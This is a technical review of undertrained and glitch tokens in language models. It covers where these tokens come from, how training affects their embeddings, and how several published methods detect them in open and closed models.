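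The third model in *From Where Words Come* was a smaller version of StarCoder2. Variable names and their parts made up 44 percent of its undertrained tokens. Together with punctuation and uppercase Latin tokens, which are also typical of code, they made up 64.8 percent. *From Where Words Come* attributes this to overfitting to large repositories, where a project may use one long variable name thousands of times and nobody outside the project uses it.

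*Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* reports on a forum member's search of OpenWebText for the sources of GPT-2's glitch tokens, which found some of them concentrated in very few files. One token, a 64-character run of "ÃÂ", occurs 9,468 times, but in only 26 of the 20,610 files, and every copy comes from archive.org. On one page, the run is 200,000 characters long. The token "@#&", a stand-in for swear words, appears in 25 files, but one file contains it 3,299 times and the others contain it one to four times each.

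A model that trains on such a page learns little from it, because the string appears in only one setting and, after the first few repetitions, the model can predict the next copy from the previous ones. If developers remove duplicate or low-quality pages before training, the model may never see the string.

### Fragments that almost never occur alone

Fragment tokens such as "lo" in the toy vocabulary are rare even without filtering or odd sources.

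*SolidGoldMagikarp III*, Rumbelow and Watkins's account of where the strings came from, lists " practition" as a token whose origin would probably remain a mystery. *A new class of glitch tokens*, a second post from the search of OpenWebText, explains it. The tokenizer has separate tokens for " practitioner" and " practitioners", so it rarely needs " practition". The token occurred 13 times in the collection, mostly in misspellings, in the unusual form " practitioning", or where a line break had split the word.

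Low counts like this are common among fragments, but only some of them cause trouble in GPT-2.

| Fragment | Files containing it | Longer token | Files containing it | Fragment glitches in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " practition" | 13 | " practitioners" | 14,646 | yes |
| "ortunately" | 14 | "Fortunately" | 15,667 | yes |
| " volunte" | 34 | " volunteers" | 20,284 | no |
| " behavi" | 65 | " behavior" | 20,609 | mostly no |

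The poster guessed that trouble starts below about 15 files. Four fragments are weak evidence for a threshold, and OpenWebText only approximates GPT-2's training data, but we should expect fragments found in fewer files to cause more trouble. A fragment that appears in a few dozen misspellings has had some training, and misspelled words appear in the same kinds of sentences as the correct ones, so the context gives good clues to what the fragment stands for.

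Whether a misspelling exposes a fragment depends on the order of the merges. GPT-2's tokenizer splits " practitionerr" into " practition" and "err" instead of " practitioner" and "r" because it learned "err" (token 8,056) before " practitioner" (token 32,110). GPT-2 numbers its tokens in the order it learned the merges, and its encoder applies earlier merges first. By the time the encoder could build " practitioner", the letters "er" are already part of "err".

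These numbers also give a rough idea of how often a fragment occurs on its own. " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42,090. Nearly every copy of " TheNitrome" must have been followed by "Fan", because the two became the most frequent remaining pair as soon as the merging procedure created " TheNitrome". A wide gap suggests that the fragment also occurred elsewhere. "GoldMagikarp" is number 42,202 and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 43,453, perhaps because Reddit also writes the name as "u/SolidGoldMagikarp", without the leading space.

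More training text should fix many undertrained word fragments. The poster would be "extremely surprised" if " practition" caused glitches in GPT-4. The string would have appeared about 500 times in GPT-J's training text if it were as common there as in OpenWebText, and if OpenWebText has about 10 billion tokens, Thomas's estimate for the original WebText. GPT-J's 200 undertrained tokens are therefore more likely to be strings missing from the Pile than fragments of ordinary English words.

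Tokens created by the last merges in a vocabulary are most at risk of being undertrained, because those merges join the rarest pairs. *MUTANT* (2025), a study of tokenizers for Indian languages, tested this with two tokenizers built from the same corpus and sharing the first 90 percent of their vocabulary. For the last 10 percent, one continued ordinary merging inside words and the other learned tokens that span several words. The researchers trained a small model with each, and the ordinary tokenizer left far more tokens whose embeddings resembled those of placeholders that never occur in training. They compared only embeddings and did not measure how many of these tokens would make a model misbehave.

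### Tokens added by hand

Tokens that developers add by hand may not occur in training. Placeholders such as GPT-J's dummy tokens are not supposed to, but other added tokens are meant for use, and how developers choose them affects how many are rare.

*Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) compares two ways of adding thousands of Estonian tokens to the tokenizer of Llama 3, Meta's open model. The naive method trains a separate tokenizer on Estonian text and appends its tokens to the list, while the other continues the merging procedure on Estonian text from the point where Llama 3's merge list ends. More of the naive method's tokens were rare in 10,000 Estonian documents that neither method had used. This makes sense because a separate tokenizer chooses its tokens by counting pieces of text that it has split in its own way. In the extended tokenizer, Llama 3's original merges run first,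 so some of those pieces rarely appear.

The experimenters computed each new token's starting embedding from those of the old tokens that previously spelled the same string. A token that hardly occurs in later training keeps this reasonable-looking embedding, so, as the paper warns, undertraining is not always immediately visible.

### Preprocessing that differs between stages

Text is usually cleaned before tokenization, and Land and Bartolo found that mismatches in this step also leave tokens untrained. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), a position paper, lists preprocessing inconsistencies, noisy data and encoding errors as sources of anomalous tokens.

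Suppose developers build a tokenizer from raw web pages, and a closing curly quotation mark followed by a comma becomes one token. Their training pipeline then converts curly quotation marks to straight ones, so that token never occurs in the model's training data. If the chat service makes the same conversion, the token only wastes a place in the vocabulary. If it doesn't, a user who pastes ordinary text containing that sequence from a word processor sends the model an untrained token. Inspecting the training text alone would not reveal the fault.

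### What training does to an unseen token

Only weight decay can change the input embedding of a token that never appears in training. At each step, decay multiplies the embedding *v* by a number slightly below one:

$$v \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,v$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, the embedding loses one part in 100,000 per step. After *n* steps the remaining fraction is

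$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\eta\lambda n}$$

This is about 37 percent after 100,000 steps and 0.7 percent after 500,000. The direction of the vector does not change.

Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, so real runs differ from this calculation. EleutherAI's *Igoro's group workspace* lists settings for a GPT-NeoX run of 150,000 steps in which the rate falls along a cosine curve. With the figures above and a constant rate, 22 percent of an unseen token's embedding would remain after 150,000 steps. If the rate fell to zero along the curve, its average would be half as high and 47 percent would remain.

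The embedding of a token that occurs only a few times in training gets a few updates and otherwise shrinks. *Train It and Forget It* describes the embeddings of rare tokens as tending to stay closer to the origin, which means they are short vectors.

Land and Bartolo note exceptions to this pattern in OLMo v1 and the GPT-NeoX and Pythia models, where weight decay either does not apply to the embeddings or applies only to tokens in the current batch, the group of texts used in one training step. In both cases, the input embedding of an unseen token keeps exactly its initial random values. Where decay affects only the tokens in the batch, an unseen token can end up with a longer vector than a token that appears constantly in training.

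A short embedding is weak evidence that weight decay shrank it. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss has about 936 tokens with very short embeddings. In *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*, fi-le inferred that these tokens had not occurred in training and that some form of weight decay had shrunk them. A commenter objected that developers normally exclude embeddings from decay. Even if the commenter is right, the tokens may still have been absent from training. If all embeddings start out short and training lengthens the ones in use, the unused ones will stay short without any decay.

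The output embedding of an unseen token, unlike the input one, changes with every prediction. Training minimizes −log *p* of the correct next token. Differentiating this with respect to the output embedding of token *t* gives the gradient, which determines how the training procedure changes each number:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_t} = (p_t - y_t)\,h$$

where *y* is 1 if *t* is the correct token and 0 otherwise. Training moves the embedding against the gradient. If *t* is correct, its embedding moves towards *h* by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*. If *t* is wrong, it moves away from *h* by an amount proportional to *p*.

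In the earlier example with *h* = (2, 1), "low" had a probability of 82 percent. If it is the correct token, its embedding moves towards *h* by 0.18 × (2, 1), or about (0.37, 0.18), times the learning rate. "Qzk" had a probability of 0.12 percent, so its embedding moves away from *h* by 0.0012 × (2, 1), or about (0.0025, 0.0012), times the learning rate. This push is tiny, but nothing ever pulls "qzk" back, whereas a rare token gets one strong pull each time it occurs.

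At the start of training, every token has roughly the same small probability. The same sequence of vectors *h* determines the gradient updates for all unseen tokens, so their vectors move in nearly the same direction, away from the average *h*. The updates shrink as the probabilities fall. Researchers can therefore find other untrained tokens by looking near a few placeholders known to be untrained.

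With tied embeddings, the drift also changes the token's input vector. Vectors that get the same pushes stay similar, which helps explain why k-means put so many of the weird tokens into the same few groups. The drift does not predict whether they will lie near the centre of the vocabulary, as " TheNitrome" does in GPT2-small, or at its edge, as the weird tokens tend to in GPT2-xl.

### Tokens that are not rare, or not unseen

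The search of OpenWebText also produced evidence that GPT-2 saw many of its glitch tokens in training. "EStream" and "cffffcc" do not occur in OpenWebText. Yet when the poster prompted GPT-2 with only "EStream", it always continued with "Control", which matches names in a software library for the game platform Steam. After "cffffcc" it almost always wrote "00" and then code, and "cffffcc00" is the code for yellow text in *World of Warcraft*. GPT-2 could only have learned these continuations from text that contained the strings.

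OpenWebText is a reconstruction, so a token that never appears in it may still have appeared in the original. The completions are better evidence than the counts, and they make it unlikely that OpenAI filtered out all the text these tokens came from before training GPT-2. They don't show whether this is also true of GPT-J, which was trained on other text, or GPT-3, whose training text OpenAI has not published.

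Some tokens on the 2023 lists are common. The token ".[" appears in 20,604 of the 20,610 files, mostly where a footnote number follows a full stop, as on Wikipedia. The poster concluded that frequency in context matters more than raw frequency. GPT-2 learns to mostly ignore tokens that don't help it predict the words that follow. Examples are a footnote bracket, a run of "ÃÂ" and, for a model that can barely read Japanese, a Japanese word next to its English translation. When a prompt asks what such a string means, the model has to rely on a token it has learned to ignore.

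In an informal check, the poster put a long run of "ÃÂ" into the middle of " Paris is the capital of". One of GPT-2's two continuations named France and the other described a large Arab country. Without the run, one named France and the other the European Union. GPT-2 did no worse with the run than without it. This fits the idea that it skips such tokens in ordinary text, but two outputs per prompt are far too few to establish that. Nobody in the discussion measured GPT-2's attention to these tokens.

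If the explanation is right, some glitch tokens are not undertrained, and adding more of the same text would not help. The model would need training on sentences where the meaning of these tokens matters.

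## How undertrained tokens are found in open models

Researchers can look for undertrained tokens without seeing the training text, because training changes the embeddings of tokens it never uses in recognizable ways. Land and Bartolo use this in an automatic procedure that checks the tokenizer, ranks the tokens by their embeddings, and then prompts the model with the top-ranked tokens. Other groups have searched for any token that a model handles badly, and some of their counts are tens of times higher.

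### Checking the tokenizer

The first stage is the check for unreachable tokens described earlier, which decodes each token and encodes the text again. It needs no trained model, so developers can run it before training.

Checking for unreachable tokens mostly uncovers configuration faults. In OLMo's tokenizer, over 200 tokens made of spaces and line breaks are unreachable because other tokens for runs of spaces take precedence. Many of them nevertheless appear to have occurred in OLMo's training data, partly because an update to the tokenizer software had changed how it split text. Unreachable tokens are therefore not always untrained. StableLM2's developers had modified GPT-4's tokenizer to split numbers into single digits, which should have made the old multi-digit tokens both unreachable and untrained. Tests at first found them untrained but still reachable, which revealed an error in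 the tokenizer's configuration.

Some tokens hold only part of a character. The euro sign takes three bytes, for example, and a token with just the first two does not correspond to any text a person could put in a prompt. Land and Bartolo drop these tokens and the unreachable ones before the next stages, because a program can't build test prompts for them. Their counts therefore leave out some tokens that may be undertrained. A token for part of a rare character can still occur in ordinary text, followed by a token for the remaining bytes.

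Many tokenizers have a token for each of the 256 possible byte values, but UTF-8, the standard way of storing characters as bytes, uses only 243 of them. The tokens for the other 13 can't occur in properly encoded text, so they are also useful as reference examples of untrained tokens.

### Ranking tokens by their embeddings

The second stage depends on whether the input and output embeddings are tied. If they are untied, the input embedding of an unseen token usually ends up short, as explained earlier. Land and Bartolo therefore rank the tokens of these models by the length, or norm, of the input embedding *e*, with the shortest first:

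$$\lVert e_t \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i e_{t,i}^2}$$

Looking for input embeddings with low norms requires no known examples of untrained tokens. It also correctly avoids flagging markers such as a start-of-text token, which the model often reads but never has to write. Its accuracy depends on how the developers set the starting values and applied weight decay. It still worked for GPT-NeoX and Pythia, where the norms of undertrained tokens were low but not near zero. It did not work for the first version of OLMo, whose developers used no weight decay, so that model needs a measure based on output embeddings.

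For models with tied embeddings, the ranking relies on the common drift of unseen tokens described earlier. An undertrained token should point the same way as tokens already known to be untrained. Land and Bartolo collect a set *R* of such tokens, which can include placeholders, unused bytes and spare rows at the end of the embedding matrix that belong to no token. They average the embeddings of this set:

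$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} u_r$$

They then rank every token by its cosine distance from this average, with the smallest first:

$$C_t = 1 - \frac{u_t \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert u_t \rVert \, \lVert u_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The lengths of the vectors don't affect the distance.

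The earlier toy model has the output embeddings (1.5, 0.5) for "low", (1, 0) for "e" and (−1, −1) for "qzk". If two placeholders have the embeddings (−1, −0.8) and (−0.8, −1.2), their average is (−0.9, −1). The cosine distance from this average is about 1.87 for "low", 1.67 for "e" and 0.001 for "qzk", so "qzk" goes to the top of the list.

In some models, particularly Google's Gemma series, all the embeddings resemble one another, which could hide the difference. A component that all output embeddings share adds the same amount to every logit, so it has no effect on the model's predictions. Land and Bartolo tried removing this shared component by subtracting the average embedding and, separately, by removing the direction in which the embeddings vary most. In Gemma 2B, the first method raised the number of confirmed tokens from 3,161 to 3,310, and the second lowered it to 2,889. Neither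 method consistently improved the results across models, so they kept the simple formula.

### Prompting the top-ranked tokens

A ranking doesn't show where undertrained tokens end and ordinary ones begin, so the third stage tests the top 2 percent of the list on the model with three prompts that make a normal token very easy to predict. The first describes a device that repeats its input exactly and gives nearly twenty examples of identical inputs and outputs. The second is a question about what a string means, after an example in which the answer begins by repeating the string. The third contains the same string many times in a row. All three work with base models.

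The model generates three tokens for each prompt. At each of the nine positions, the researchers record the probability that the model assigned to the token they are testing. They confirm the token as undertrained if even the highest of these probabilities is below 1 percent:

$$\max_{i,j}\; p_{ij}(t) < 0.01$$

Here *i* is the prompt and *j* the position. Taking the maximum avoids flagging a normal token by accident, for example because the model writes a quotation mark or a space first. A token passes as normal if the model gives it a non-negligible probability in any of the three prompts.

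OLMo v1.7 is the best test of the procedure because its training data is public. Land and Bartolo compared the rankings with the number of times each token appeared in the first pass through the data. All of their embedding measures correlated strongly with these counts, from tokens that never appeared to tokens that appeared billions of times.

They also ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens instead of only the top 2 percent. The full run confirmed 191 tokens. Testing only the 993 tokens shortlisted by input norm had confirmed 175 of these, or 92 percent. Of the roughly 48,600 tokens outside the shortlist, only about one in 3,000 failed the prompts. Shortlists based on the other measures gave between 177 and 179 confirmed tokens, a range that includes the 178 given earlier for OLMo.

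This result may not hold for every model. The prompts confirmed 18 percent of the shortlist in OLMo, but 83 percent in Qwen1.5 32B (2,450 of 2,966) and 62 percent in Gemma 2B. When the prompts confirm most of a shortlist, there are probably more undertrained tokens just below the cut-off, so the counts for Qwen1.5 32B and Gemma 2B are better treated as minimums.

The prompts can also give wrong results for individual tokens. A model with a strong bias towards English may answer with a translation of a foreign word, and so give the word itself a low probability even though it learned the word well. The start-of-text marker in Jamba failed because it occurs only as input. The opposite error, in which an undertrained token passes, is probably more common, because the prompts repeat a string so many times that a model may copy a token it would mishandle in an ordinary question. Land and Bartolo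 acknowledge that some tokens that pass their test can still cause wrong behaviour.

### Clusters of glitch tokens

Some researchers look for tokens that models fail to handle instead of starting from the training history. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues tested seven models that use three tokenizers with 182,517 vocabulary entries in total. They gave each model three tasks for every token: repeat the string, spell it with hyphens between the characters, and state its length. Each prompt included three worked examples and the beginning of the answer.

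They score a token by the number of tasks it passes. With *r*, *s* and *l* equal to 1 for a correct repetition, spelling and length and 0 otherwise, the glitch score is

$$C(t) = -(r_t + s_t + l_t)$$

and a token is a glitch token if the score is −2 or higher. In other words, one failure in three is enough. This gave 7,895 glitch tokens.

Three of the researchers sorted the tokens into five types by hand, first separately and then together. The table gives the share of each type in three of the models.

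| Type | Example | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7b-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several words joined together | "ByPrimaryKey" | 8% | 3% | 20% |
| Letters that form no word | " davidjl" | 26% | 6% | 27% |
| Only characters that aren't letters | "]!=" | 36% | 48% | 5% |
| Letters mixed with other characters | "\GeneratedValue" | 17% | 35% | 2% |
| Any character outside basic English text | "réalis" | 13% | 8% | 46% |

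The mix of token types depends mostly on the tokenizer. Punctuation strings and code fragments dominate the GPT-4 list, and words with accented or non-Latin letters dominate the Llama 2 list, including ordinary words in languages other than English.

The wrong answers were sorted into five kinds: spelling mistakes, refusals, unrelated completions, repetitions of the question, and random characters. When GPT-4 failed to repeat a token, it produced random characters in 72 percent of cases and repeated or queried the question in 24 percent. In the spelling task, simple spelling mistakes were the most common failure in five of the seven models. Every wrong length counts as an unrelated completion, so the classification doesn't explain why models miscount. The refusals include GPT-4 declining to repeat an offensive word, which results from safety training and is unrelated to how well the model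 learned the token.

When Li and colleagues plotted the embeddings of Llama-2-7b-chat, most of the glitch tokens lay close together. Their search program, GlitchHunter, uses this to avoid testing every token. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours in embedding space and gives the link from token *i* to token *j* the weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

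where *d* is the distance between the two embeddings and ρ is the distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always gets a weight of 1, and the others get less. The program chooses the scale σ for each token so that its 50 weights add up to log₂ 50, or about 5.6. This adjusts for the fact that some regions are more crowded than others.

GlitchHunter then uses the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for dividing networks, to split the tokens into groups with strong links inside them. It tests a random 5 percent of each group and discards the groups whose samples contain no glitch tokens. It links the remaining tokens again, splits them into new groups, and repeats the process until it discards nothing. It classifies all the tokens left at the end as glitch tokens, including those it never tested.

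Across eight open models, 99.4 percent of the tokens GlitchHunter flagged were glitch tokens by the three-task test (precision), and it found 63 percent of all such tokens (recall). Picking the k-means cluster nearest the centre of the embedding space, which resembles how Rumbelow and Watkins first noticed the tokens, gave a precision of 30 percent and a recall of 24 percent. GlitchHunter took about 73 minutes per model on average, compared with about six hours for testing every token.

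### Signals inside the model

A token's embedding does not show how the model processes it in later layers. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined the intermediate layers while models processed a request to repeat a token. It recorded the attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, and the activations in the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately.

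In Llama-2-7b-chat, the activations for normal tokens formed a fairly dense cluster, while those for glitch tokens were scattered. The differences were largest from layer 19 to layer 31, near the end of the model. Qwen-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct showed similar differences.

GlitchProber uses these differences to predict which tokens will fail. It works as follows.

1. It picks a random 10 percent of the vocabulary and asks the model to repeat each token, which labels the token as normal or glitchy.
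2. For each of these tokens, it records the internal values in selected layers (19 to 28 in Llama 2) and compresses them to 75 numbers.
3. It trains a support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for a boundary between two groups of points, on the labelled tokens.
4. It records the same values for the rest of the vocabulary and classifies each token.
5. It runs the repetition test on every token that the classifier flagged and keeps only those that fail.

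Most of the saving comes from the fourth step. The program runs the model only once for each token it checks to get the internal values, whereas a full answer takes about twenty runs, one for each token the model writes. The program took 89 minutes per model on average, compared with 473 for GlitchHunter and 1,610 for testing every token.

Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 100 percent, but the fifth step guarantees this because it applies the same test that defines a glitch token. Recall, which is more informative, averaged 64 percent over five models. Testing more tokens directly adds little beyond what those tests find themselves. With a 70 percent sample, the direct tests alone should find about 70 percent of the glitch tokens, and the recall for Llama 2 was 78 percent.

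The method adds evidence that models process these tokens differently well beyond the embedding layer. But it needs labels from a behavioural test, so errors in that test carry over to the classifier, which learns to recognize tokens that the model will fail to repeat, whatever the reason.

### Searching for uncertainty

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, a paper that later appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, search for tokens that leave the model unsure what to write. Their prompt asks the model to repeat a string and already contains the beginning of the answer, up to the opening quotation mark. The next token should therefore be the one they are testing. They measure the uncertainty of this prediction by its entropy:

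$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when one token has a probability of 1 and highest when all tokens are equally likely. For the earlier toy prediction of 82, 18 and 0.1 percent, the entropy is about 0.48, compared with 1.10 for three equally likely tokens.

Computing the entropy for each token would mean running the model on the whole vocabulary, so GlitchMiner estimates it. Starting from a token *a*, it computes the gradient of the entropy, which gives the rate at which the entropy changes as the embedding moves in each direction. It then estimates the entropy for a nearby token *t*:

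$$\hat{H}(t) = H(a) + \nabla H(a) \cdot (e_t - e_a)$$

If the entropy at *a* is 2, the gradient is (0.5, −1), and the embedding of *t* differs from that of *a* by (0.2, −0.1), the estimated entropy at *t* is 2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.2. These linear estimates become less accurate with distance, so the program considers only the 32 nearest neighbours it has not yet checked. It tests the eight with the highest estimates, computes their actual entropies, and continues from the token whose entropy is highest.

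In GlitchMiner, a token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it with each of three different prompts. This is stricter than GlitchProber's single request and much stricter than requiring failure on only one of three tasks. On average over ten models, 612 of the first 1,000 tokens that GlitchMiner checked were glitch tokens, as were 368 of the next 1,000. Wu and colleagues report a 10.5 percent improvement over the best earlier method for the first 1,000 tokens.

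The search doesn't rely on assumptions about what the embedding of an undertrained token looks like, so in principle it can find tokens that a ranking by norm would miss. But it can miss tokens that a model gets wrong with high confidence. If a model gave "distribute" a probability near 1 when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", the entropy would be close to 0 and would not guide the search toward that token.

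### Testing every token

The simplest method is to test every token in the vocabulary, as Rumbelow and Watkins did in 2023 with one kind of request. Models run fast enough to do this in hours. Tang and colleagues use GlitchQuiz, a test from their earlier paper, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (USENIX Security 2026). GlitchQuiz has the same three tasks as GlitchHunter, with more varied prompts.

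The model must repeat the token's string byte for byte, spell out its characters in the right order, and give the correct character count. A token is a glitch token if the model fails any of these tasks, and normal otherwise. The test covers every vocabulary entry, including tokens for parts of characters. If a token does not decode to valid text, the model has to list and count its bytes.

In ten recent models, between 11.9 and 19.5 percent of the vocabulary failed. Tang and colleagues found 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or 17.17 percent of its 128,256-token vocabulary. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556, or 0.43 percent, in Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with a vocabulary of the same size.

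### Why the counts disagree

Differences between the two Llama releases are unlikely to explain a fortyfold gap in published counts. The gap is even wider for Llama 2 7B.

| Study | Test | Tokens that failed | Share of 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% in all three prompts, for the top 2% of the ranking | 20 | 0.06% |
| Li and colleagues | Any failure in repetition, spelling or length, with worked examples | about 2,300 | 7% |
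| Zhang and colleagues | One request to repeat the token, without examples | 6,425 | 20% |

The first count is for the base model, and the other two are for the chat version. The 2,300 figure follows from GlitchHunter's recall on this model.

In the last two rows, a single repetition task surprisingly found almost three times as many glitch tokens as a test that included repetition, spelling and length. The main visible difference is the prompt. Li and colleagues showed the model three examples and began the answer for it, while Zhang and colleagues asked it to repeat and return the token. The wording of the request can evidently matter more than the number of tasks. It also affects how well a search method appears to do. GlitchHunter's recall on this model was 65 percent against the first list and 30 percent against the second.

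For the Llama 3 models, the gap of 21,470 tokens can be broken down using the results of Tang and colleagues. Their total includes 11,733 tokens that fail the repetition task, 4,846 more that fail the spelling task, and another 5,447 that fail the length task. The spelling and length tasks therefore account for just under half of the gap. The rest comes from the difference between the two repetition tests, since 11,733 tokens fail one and 556 fail the other.

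The 2 percent shortlist explains little of the difference between the tests' results. It limited Land and Bartolo to 2,540 candidates, but when they dropped it for OLMo, the count rose only from 175 to 191. The difference comes mostly from the tests' different criteria for failure.

Suppose a model is asked to repeat " cat" and gives a probability of 90 percent to "cat", without the space, and 5 percent to " cat". The token passes the strict test, because 5 percent is well above the 1 percent threshold. A test that compares the most probable answer with the original string byte for byte would fail it. The strict test also shows the model the string many times, which makes copying easier.

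Land and Bartolo's test is more demanding than GlitchQuiz in one respect, because it checks whether the model can write a particular token, while GlitchQuiz checks whether it can write the string. A model that can write " SolidGoldMagikarp" only in smaller pieces would pass GlitchQuiz's repetition task but fail Land and Bartolo's test. The 556 tokens are therefore not necessarily a subset of the 22,026.

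### Whether spelling and counting reveal undertraining

Depending on the model, 15 to 29 percent of the tokens that fail GlitchQuiz fail only its length task. A model should have difficulty spelling an undertrained token and counting its characters, because the token's embedding holds little information about the string. This leaves open whether a well-trained token can also fail.

Comparing models of different sizes helps answer this. The two Llama 3.1 models in the table share a vocabulary, as do the two Gemma 4 models.

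| Model | Fail repetition | Pass repetition, fail spelling | Fail only length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10,049 | 3,439 | 2,390 | 15,878 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11,733 | 4,846 | 5,447 | 22,026 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21,740 | 7,820 | 6,485 | 36,045 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 23,464 | 11,688 | 13,135 | 48,287 |

The smaller model in each pair fails only slightly more often at repetition but more than twice as often at length alone. If the models in a pair learned from roughly the same text, a token is about equally rare for both, so rarity can't explain the difference. The smaller models are less skilled at counting letters.

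Models sometimes fail to repeat or spell strings that aren't rare, and their wrong answers often show that they know the token. Llama-2-13b-chat spelled "marzo", the Italian and Spanish word for March, as "m-a-r-c-h-o". It could only have mixed in the English word if it had learned what "marzo" means. The same model repeated the German word "wurden" as "werden", another form of the same verb. Vicuna-13b, fine-tuned from Llama, failed to spell "doesn", the part of "doesn't" left after the tokenizer splits off the ending.

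Li and colleagues also counted glitch tokens in datasets used to train chat models. In one of these, Alpaca, 4.2 percent of all tokens were glitch tokens for Llama-2-7b-chat, and the average over their seven models was 3.4 percent. They took this as a sign that glitch tokens are a practical problem. It is also strong evidence that their list is not a list of undertrained tokens, because truly undertrained tokens would almost never appear in the text. The glitch tokens make up about 7 percent of the Llama 2 vocabulary, and a few very common ones may account for most of the 4.2 percent.

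Models with the same tokenizer also differ in which tokens are glitch tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared 65 percent of their glitch tokens, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 shared only 34 percent. Meta trained both Llama 2 models on the same data, so their lists should be much more alike if the failures depended mainly on how often a token appeared in that data.

Tang and colleagues defend the length task by pointing out that at least 80 percent of each vocabulary passes it. To them, this suggests that the failures come from particular tokens rather than a general inability to count. However, a model that can count short strings but struggles with long ones would produce the same result, since most vocabulary entries are short. Breaking down the failures by string length would distinguish the two explanations.

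Their repair results are a better argument. When they gave the models the same strings split into different tokens, 85 percent of the glitch tokens passed all three tasks. So the models could handle most of the strings, and the problem was the original token. But this still doesn't show that the token was undertrained. Smaller tokens are closer to individual letters, so splitting any string into them should make it easier to spell and count, however often the original token occurred in training.

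The broad definition is useful in practice because a user who gets a wrong answer does not care how often a token occurred in training. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model correctly linked "fort awesome" to a library of icons but described "fortawesome", a single token, as a game about building forts. They also took 2,000 tokens that failed GlitchQuiz in each of five models and tested them in three realistic tasks: answering a question about the named thing, copying a string, and completing a name in code. The models failed at least one task for 71 percent of the tokens. To tell how much of this is due to the tokens, we would need the failure rate for normal tokens on the same tasks.

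The strict count is a much more credible estimate of undertraining. Even if all 556 tokens from Llama 3 8B were among the 22,026 from Llama 3.1 8B, they would make up only 2.5 percent of them. The strict count probably misses some tokens that appeared a few dozen times in training and were learned poorly, so the true share of undertrained tokens may well be higher than 0.43 percent, but the GlitchQuiz results give no reason to think it is near 17 percent. Researchers could check this directly with OLMo, whose token counts are public, by running GlitchQuiz on its whole vocabulary and seeing whether the failure rate falls steadily as tokens become more common or stays high among tokens that appeared millions of times in training.

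## Glitch tokens in models whose weights are closed

Ranking tokens by their embeddings, as Land and Bartolo did, requires a model's weights, and OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models secret. Outsiders can still search such a model for glitch tokens if they have its tokenizer. The search takes much less work if the company has also released an open model with the same tokenizer.

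### What a public tokenizer and an open model provide

With the tokenizer, a researcher can list every vocabulary entry and see how any text will be split into tokens. The researcher can then ask the closed model to repeat each string, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-4. Closed models normally accept text but not token numbers, so the researcher also has to check that each string is encoded as the intended token. A missing space or an extra character next to the string can change how it is split.

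Testing every token this way is expensive. OpenAI's GPT-5 has about 200,000 tokens, so asking four questions about each takes about 800,000 requests. If an open model uses the same tokenizer, researchers can find the tokens with unusual embeddings in that model and test those first.

This shortcut assumes that the two models learned from similar text, which a shared tokenizer does not guarantee, as the comparison of OLMo v1.7 with Pythia showed. Tokens found in the open model are therefore only candidates, which have to be checked against the closed model's answers.

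### Long vectors in gpt-oss

In September 2025, fi-le, whose post on gpt-oss was discussed earlier, used this approach on GPT-5. OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 use the o200k tokenizer, and so does gpt-oss.

In one example, fi-le asked GPT-5 to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population". It answered "ആളുകൾ", which is Malayalam for "people". The two words are close in meaning, so GPT-5 had evidently learned something about the token, though not enough to reproduce it.

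To find candidates, fi-le computed the norm of every row in gpt-oss's embedding matrix. The very short vectors, with norms of about 2, belonged mostly to reserved special tokens and single bytes. The only unusual token among them was five bytes long. Its first two bytes form a Chinese character in an older encoding, and the other three form another character in UTF-8. Together, the two characters mean "border gate".

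Among tokens with characters outside basic English text, the longest vectors were those of words in languages such as Abkhaz, Armenian and Thai and of phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography sites. The lottery phrase "彩娱乐彩票" had a norm of 207.7. The highest norm among English tokens was 246.7, for " accordingly".

The usual ranking, which starts with the shortest vectors, would miss the spam tokens because almost all the shortest vectors here belong to placeholders. The suspect tokens are far from the average embedding, unlike " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J, which is close to it. Their embeddings are also more similar to one another than token embeddings usually are.

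One possible explanation is that the spam tokens are rare but not unseen. Many developers train with Adam, a procedure that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If a token has hardly ever occurred, that estimate is near zero, and a single occurrence causes a large change. With Adam's standard settings, a first gradient *g* late in training moves a number in the embedding by a total of about

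$$\eta\,\frac{|g|}{\sqrt{0.001\,g^2}} \approx 32\,\eta$$

over the following steps, where η is the learning rate and 0.001 is the weight of the newest gradient in the running estimate. The size of *g* cancels out. A common word moves by roughly η or less at each step, and many of its moves cancel because it appears in varied sentences. Spam phrases appear in nearly identical surroundings, so their few large moves would tend to point the same way. Checking this would require OpenAI's training settings.

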